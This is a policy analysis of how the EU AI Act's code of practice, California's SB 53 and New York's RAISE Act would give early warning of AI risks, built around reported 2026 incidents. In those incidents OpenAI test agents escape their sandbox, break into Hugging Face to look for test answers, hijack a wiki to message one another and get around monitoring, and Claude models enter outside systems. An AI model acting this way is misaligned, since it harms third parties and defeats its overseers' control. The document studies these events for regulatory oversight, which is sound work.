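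The Act leaves most of the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in their own way. The rules on dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

### One model's path to release

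A hypothetical model illustrates how the system works. It takes $4.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP to train, like the earlier example for compute thresholds. Its developer has signed the code and spends 90 days on pretraining and another 60 on post-training and testing.

| When | What the developer must do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the compute threshold | Notify the Commission | Law (Article 52) |
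| Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release | Approve a safety framework, then send it to the AI Office within five business days | Code |
| During development, at trigger points the developer chooses | Run lighter tests | Code |
| Before release | Complete a full risk assessment | Law (Article 55) for the assessment, code for its timing |
| By release | Give the AI Office a Model Report | Code |
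| After release | Monitor the model and give outside evaluators access | Code |
| At least every six months, for the developer's most capable models | Update the Model Report | Code |
| After a serious incident | Report it without undue delay | Law (Article 55), with fixed deadlines in the code |

The developer knows from its training plan that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission around the start of pretraining. The AI Office therefore learns about the model about five months before release, but at that point it does not know what the model will be able to do.

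The safety framework sets out how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each main risk, it defines tiers of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each tier requires. Developers must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, which would be relevant to an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. CSET notes that developers choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but fixing the tiers in advance makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

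For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 of the code also requires the developer to estimate in its framework when it will have a model above the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The developer can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. This is the closest the system comes to a warning before a capability exists. The Commission is considering combining forecasts from the whole industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

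Combined forecasts would be easier to check than a single company's. Suppose ten developers each give a 10% chance of reaching their next cyber tier within six months, and four of them reach it. If the forecasts were accurate and the developers progressed independently, four or more would do so only about 1% of the time, so the AI Office would have good reason to think the forecasts were too low. But developers copy each other's methods and tend to progress together, which weakens the evidence. The forecasts would also omit any danger that developers hadn't thought to define tiers for.

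Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, which can be automated, during development. The developer sets the trigger points for these tests in its framework, and they can include dates, amounts of compute, stages of development or a wider group of users. If the developer tested after every $10^{25}$ operations, it would test the example model on about days 19, 38, 56 and 75 of pretraining. An ability that formed on day 40 would go unnoticed for more than two weeks. A worrying result should lead the developer to test more thoroughly, but the code doesn't require the developer to tell the AI Office straight away.

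Measure 3.2, part of the full assessment before release, is the measure most directly aimed at emergent risk. It requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviours, the limits of the model's capabilities and "emergent properties". However, the code sets no minimum amount of this testing, so a developer could do very little of it.

The AI Office learns the results from the Model Report. Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain all the test results relevant to systemic risk, an explanation of how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including an example, while 300 would have about a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to find rare behaviour.

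The Model Report must also describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies. The AI Office could therefore learn of an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic without having to ask. But the code requires only a high-level description, which may be too vague to reveal one.

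Developers must send the report without redactions, apart from any that national security laws require. They can send it up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they immediately supply an interim version. This version must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the full test results. The AI Office might therefore not see the example model's full results until three weeks after customers start using it, and nearly six months after the notification.

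A developer that keeps a model for its own use may never have to write a Model Report. The code says developers should use a model only if its risks are acceptable, but the full assessment and the report become due when the model goes on the market. The AI Office might learn about such a model only from the six-month outlook in a report on another model.

### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to keep collecting information about a model once customers are using it. The suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs.

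Developers must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The evaluators therefore have more control over what they publish than METR had at Anthropic, although they see only the model, not the company's internal records. The developer doesn't have to offer this access if it can show that the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

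The developer must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. It must update the report sooner if it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because further training has changed the model's behaviour. If the developer plans such a change itself, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

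This rule might not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI could have concluded from its good test results that the update needed no new assessment. A regulator reading the reports would have known no more than the managers who approved the update.

### Incident deadlines and when they start

The law requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code turns this into four deadlines for an initial report.

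| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

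A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The developer then sends an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a false alarm should do the developer little harm.

The time limits run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, the site's operator closed registration for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only in September, saying they had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

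Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report on RubyGems. The article added that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. Even if this one counted as a serious breach, OpenAI could have met the five-day deadline months after the incident. If it first linked its agents to the incident on 1 September, a report on 6 September would have been on time, 117 days after RubyGems closed its registrations.

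In another case that spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months. They wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when. OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

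The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki fits none of the code's categories neatly. It did little obvious damage, but it showed that many agents could coordinate without permission, which a regulator would want to know about early. Deadlines that depend on serious harm are badly suited to this kind of warning. The code asks developers to consider near misses in their risk assessments and Model Reports, but it sets no fixed deadline for reporting a near miss on its own.

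*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise argues that developers may not have to report every future incident, although the Act did cover the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### What the AI Office can do itself

Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and other information from a developer. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the developer's model if that information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

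*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's parameters and source code for an evaluation, as well as any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Otherwise, the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them well.

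Access of this kind would show what a model can do, but METR also needed interviews and staff records to learn how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to AP, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. However, a legal analysis on Mondaq describes the power to interview people and inspect offices only for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, not the models behind them. The AI Office could probably still make a written request for data on research automation, since the code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

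Under Article 93, the Commission can order a developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also impose these fines for ignoring a request for information. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

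The Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An alarming test result might not be enough if the developer has followed the rules.

A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the AI Office under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Such an alert would not have to go through the developer, and it could draw attention to a dangerous model that the compute threshold had missed. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without first advertising for applicants, which should save time.

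The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a problem and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. They could report problems during training or internal deployment, when outsiders normally see almost nothing. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, but they cannot use it anonymously.

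According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, the Commission also gave METR and the testing company EquiStamp contracts in late 2025 to build tools that will help officials judge the risk from powerful models. Epoch AI has a contract to support the Commission's work on loss of control.

Hiring such groups to carry out formal evaluations could be more complicated, because the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The people who know a developer best may therefore be the hardest to present as independent of it. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, would presumably count, though it would not automatically rule METR out.

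### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler is also closer to the events, as a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office.

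The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, wrote that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

More than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 companies received questions about copyright and training data, as TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

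The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The AI Office also sent guidance on how to arrange an external evaluation.

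These questions are sensible for a warning system because weak monitoring or restricted access for evaluators would make every other signal less reliable. But they mostly concern developers' procedures, so the answers may show how a company looks for dangerous abilities and not whether its next model has any.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The requests were probably not a new round, because Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, as the August questions did.

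The requests were still the only formal step that AFP reported in October in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a story carried by The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules had already forced developers to hand over information, but declined to give details. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the developers' answers contained any warning.

According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers informal technical dialogues with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue can be faster than a legal procedure, but it works best with developers that are willing to cooperate.

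### Models still in testing

The incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing models, which is when a warning would be most useful. The extent of the AI Office's powers at that stage is disputed. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori says that the Act is product legislation built around placing something on the market, so applying it to an unreleased model raises difficult questions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have argued that current rules do not cover research, testing or development.

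The Commission rejects this. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main pretraining run until its retirement. Regnier said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. But under Regnier's description, the Commission would act after a model had already caused trouble, while the broader statement to Soares would allow it to ask about a model earlier. The Commission could settle much of the dispute by using its powers on an unreleased model.

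Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, sees a further problem with withdrawing a model after an incident. The developer can reply that it has fixed the fault or moved on to a different model. Pandit would prefer clear rules about what the Commission can require to prevent a repeat, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer solves the problem.

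Getting access to models can also be slow. In May 2026, before the powers took effect, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access but talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, KFGO reported. AFP reports that American export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can now demand access, but it might order an American developer to hand over a model that the developer's own government had told it not to export.

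The same official said the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Regnier insists the rules are "fully fit for purpose". Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models, so it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it.

### Staff and foresight

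In July 2025, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in total to implement the Act. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that, before the enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of parliament that the unit had over 40 staff and the office over 140. At the end of July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional staff, but in October AFP put the total at only about 125. The sources may be counting different groups. Even if all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would still have been about 20 people short of the 100 the chairs wanted.

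A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The present staff could handle some of the work. Ten developers each updating one Model Report every six months would produce only 20 updates a year, plus a report for each new model. But the same unit also has to test models, follow up incidents and answer developers' lawyers. The chairs thought the quality of staff mattered as much as their number. They praised AISI for paying far more than the usual government salary, recruiting in person in California and hiring quickly, and urged the Commission to change its own recruitment rules.

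The chairs also asked for a foresight unit. They found the AI Office's staff exceptional but constantly busy with urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the latest AI research and work out what it meant for the office. This is a serious gap in a system for detecting emergent risks, because a case officer who checks whether a report is complete may not notice that three developers have described the same unexpected ability.

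The Commission does not appear to have created such a unit. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and its contractors and the developers' forecasts could provide some of the same information. But someone inside the AI Office would still need time to compare this information and the authority to act on it.

### Companies that have not signed

The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The company still has to notify the Commission of its most advanced models, assess their risks and report serious incidents, and the AI Office can investigate and fine it like any other developer.

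But the code is the source of the specific measures that could provide early warning, including the forecast of the next risk tier, the tests at trigger points and the six-month outlook. The AI Office would have to request this information from Meta, and would need to know what to ask for. The code also sets the incident deadlines, so a non-signatory has to report a cyberattack by its model "without undue delay" but has no five-day deadline. Borak names Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in the hacking incidents that preceded the August requests.

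## California's reporting law and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where SB 53 relies mainly on developers to report on themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. A state would want to hear about this kind of event early.

### What developers must publish and report

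The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would not meet this definition, however many people it affected.

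| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the time of release | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The Office of Emergency Services |
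| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of discovering the danger | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The Office of Emergency Services (OES) normally coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

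The transparency report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions, and they must keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to show that version to anyone, whereas under the EU's code developers give the AI Office a nearly unredacted report.

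Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. The law sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident.

The deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind can give warning before any harm, and it doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to bring out the behaviour. If thieves copied a model's parameters and nobody was hurt, the developer usually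 wouldn't have to report the theft to California, although the EU's code would give it five days to report.

### Protection for insiders

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It also cannot punish them for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

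Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

Unlike the rest of SB 53, these protections cover dangers from any of the company's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. But an engineer who maintains the training computers and notices something odd there may not count as a covered employee, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

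### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53, including its definition of a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Developers must also send it the summaries on internal use every quarter unless it agrees to another schedule, and it can share these summaries with other government bodies.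 SB 53 explicitly permits such sharing only for incident reports and employees' reports. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and large developers will pay the office's costs.

### Who knew about the break-in, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

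Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The dates of the attack itself come from International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 recorded actions.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
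| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, then repairs the service and resumes testing | Security staff, who do not realise what the message board means |
| 9 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops them, without knowing whose they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
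| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its role, having told Hugging Face | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report | Everyone, in detail |

OpenAI had the earliest chance to act. The team made its observation in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the people who led the response on 5 July never learned why it mattered. They fixed the service and restarted the tests.

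OpenAI later searched its records and found another possible warning signal. During a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment and sent one another unauthorised messages. Only OpenAI could have seen this behaviour. It had tuned its monitor using what it learned from the investigation, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would have raised an alarm at the time, or how many false alarms it would have given.

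The choice of tasks might have been a simpler clue. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A developer with too few people to review every run could start with agents stuck on tasks that no model has solved.

Hugging Face could contain the attack and preserve the evidence, but it could not ask the agents' owner to stop them. Law enforcement had a complaint but no suspect. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

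Others learned even later. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. An organisation checking its own logs for similar activity wouldn't have known which days to look at. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that on 25 July Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences. The full account came 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement.

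### What the authorities could do

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei of the European Parliament, who complained that an agent had attacked another company's systems and "we learned of it from a corporate blog". However, a European Commission official said that OpenAI had privately informed the Commission before the incident became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

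Both statements can be true, since a private briefing to the Commission doesn't reach members of parliament. OpenAI made the link on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so it could have told the Commission about its role at most a day before the public. The Commission could have done little with that notice beyond asking questions, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August.

California's SB 53 was already in force. Incident reports to OES are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't use such a request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report. OpenAI may not have been required to file one. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law, who thought the incident "(seemingly) wouldn't qualify" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

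The text of SB 53 supports this reading. Nobody died or was injured, and Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI could argue that they did so without deceiving it, or that the episode didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second argument would be awkward for OpenAI because it called the incident a "warning shot". It is also unclear whether the prototype crossed the $10^{26}$ threshold, since OpenAI has said only that it was comparable in scale to its released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

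Even if SB 53 had applied, its deadline would have made no difference. Its 15 days, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 4 August, and New York's 72 hours on 23 July. OpenAI went public before either date. The damaging delay was the ten days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's alert, and no deadline that starts at discovery can shorten that. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident. If the form also included the date of discovery, the state could at least see how long each developer takes to notice a problem.

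### Rules tied to release

The duties that depend on release also didn't apply to the prototype. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. The transparency report is due only when a model is deployed, so OpenAI never had to publish one for the prototype.

The summaries on internal use are therefore California's main source of information about unreleased models. According to Transformer, a single AI science adviser at OES reviews them. SB 53 sets no minimum content for the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies objected. Transformer quotes Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that outsiders have no way to know what the companies write.

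A three-month schedule is also slow for research models. OpenAI began the prototype's reinforcement learning in May or June and had deactivated the model by 28 July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries.

EU law has a much lower threshold for harm than California's, since a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, but its main duties are more closely tied to the market. The digitalisation expert Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report incidents also relates to market access. The Commission interprets its powers more broadly.

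The Commission had a stronger position in this case than it might next time, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Its agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under the Act to secure it and report serious incidents. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had no such duties.

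Without a clear rule, each company decides when to disclose an incident. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after making the link. But Transformer found that OpenAI had waited at least ten weeks to disclose that another unreleased model had posted test results publicly against instructions. OpenAI paused internal use of that model.

### One disclosure leads to others

OpenAI's announcement apparently prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 and found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

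Three cases in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000. A spot check of 10,000 runs would have had only about a one in five chance of finding any of them, so Anthropic needed a reason to search nearly everything.

The AZB's *AI Safety Fears Grow as Rogue Models Test the Limits of Control* describes two more disclosures that followed. AISI reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had created fake identities and attempted actions associated with cyberattacks during one of its evaluations. Meta reported that a configuration error in an external test had given one of its systems internet access.

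These incidents had different causes. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, so its case is better evidence of how models behave under those conditions than of failed containment. Meta's case reportedly resulted from a mistake in setting up a test. A regulator counting incidents would have seen a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, partly because companies were looking harder. The true rate before July is unknown because hardly anyone had looked for such incidents.

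After any serious incident, a regulator could therefore learn more with little effort by asking every large developer to search its logs for the same pattern and report both the number of runs searched and the number of cases found. Three cases in 140,000 runs is useful evidence, whereas "no known incidents" may only mean that nobody looked. A company's own search can still miss incidents. As The Next Web notes, outside researchers discovered the takeover of the German wiki, which none of the existing monitoring had caught.

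### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state makes two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law and one under its public nuisance law. Neither claim is under SB 53, so the state's most forceful response to the incident rests on general laws that it could have used without that act.

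Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested agents under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that they were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's own account of late May supports the allegation that it missed signs. The court has not yet ruled on anything, including whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

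The subpoena and the wider investigation also produced new information about how often OpenAI lost control of agents. By the time of the lawsuit, the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, but the complaint says it had told investigators of more than 80. These are OpenAI's own reports of lost control during testing, and many of the incidents may have been minor.

In another alleged incident, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and used an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape than in July, but was still slow to respond to one.

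The state wants the court to order OpenAI to use secure test environments, improve its monitoring and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size.

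OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Anthropic's disclosure supports the claim that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI missed its own warnings.

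The lawsuit could also lead other developers to publish less, because OpenAI disclosed far more than SB 53 required and some of its admissions now help the state's case. Compulsory reporting would then become more important.

### How well California is carrying out the law

Six days before the lawsuit, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a critical first step and argue that it eases the evidence dilemma by producing information that later policies can use. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check what the companies say. Singer and colleagues expect early decisions, such as how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, to shape the system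 for years.

So far, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law lacks a systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this, since it gives OES no power to test a model or inspect a company. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from January 2028. According to Transformer, these will check whether a company follows its safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good.

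The attorney general's investigation shows that California can demand more information than a company chooses to publish. But the subpoena came three months after the attack, and it took an incident that made headlines worldwide to prompt it.

Singer and colleagues accept that the law is not enough by itself. They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They are well informed but not detached. Singer also co-wrote the 2025 California report that first outlined the approach. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

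From January 2027, OES must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If Arnold is right that few incidents qualify, the summary could contain almost nothing for a year in which OpenAI alone told investigators of more than 80 losses of control. By the same month, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

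## How fast a regulator would have to respond

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If $L$ is the lead time between the warning signal and the harm, a regulator needs

$$L > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{report}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

The four delays are the time until someone recognises what the signal means, the time until the regulator hears about it, the time the regulator takes to choose a response, and the time the response takes to work.

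About 42 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board. Suppose the team had understood this at once, OpenAI had taken the 15 days that California allows for incident reports, an official with the power to stop the tests had taken ten days to decide, and the shutdown had taken one day. The tests would have ended after 26 days, about 16 days before the attack. In reality, the first delay lasted all 42 days because the warning never reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

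### How much changes during each delay

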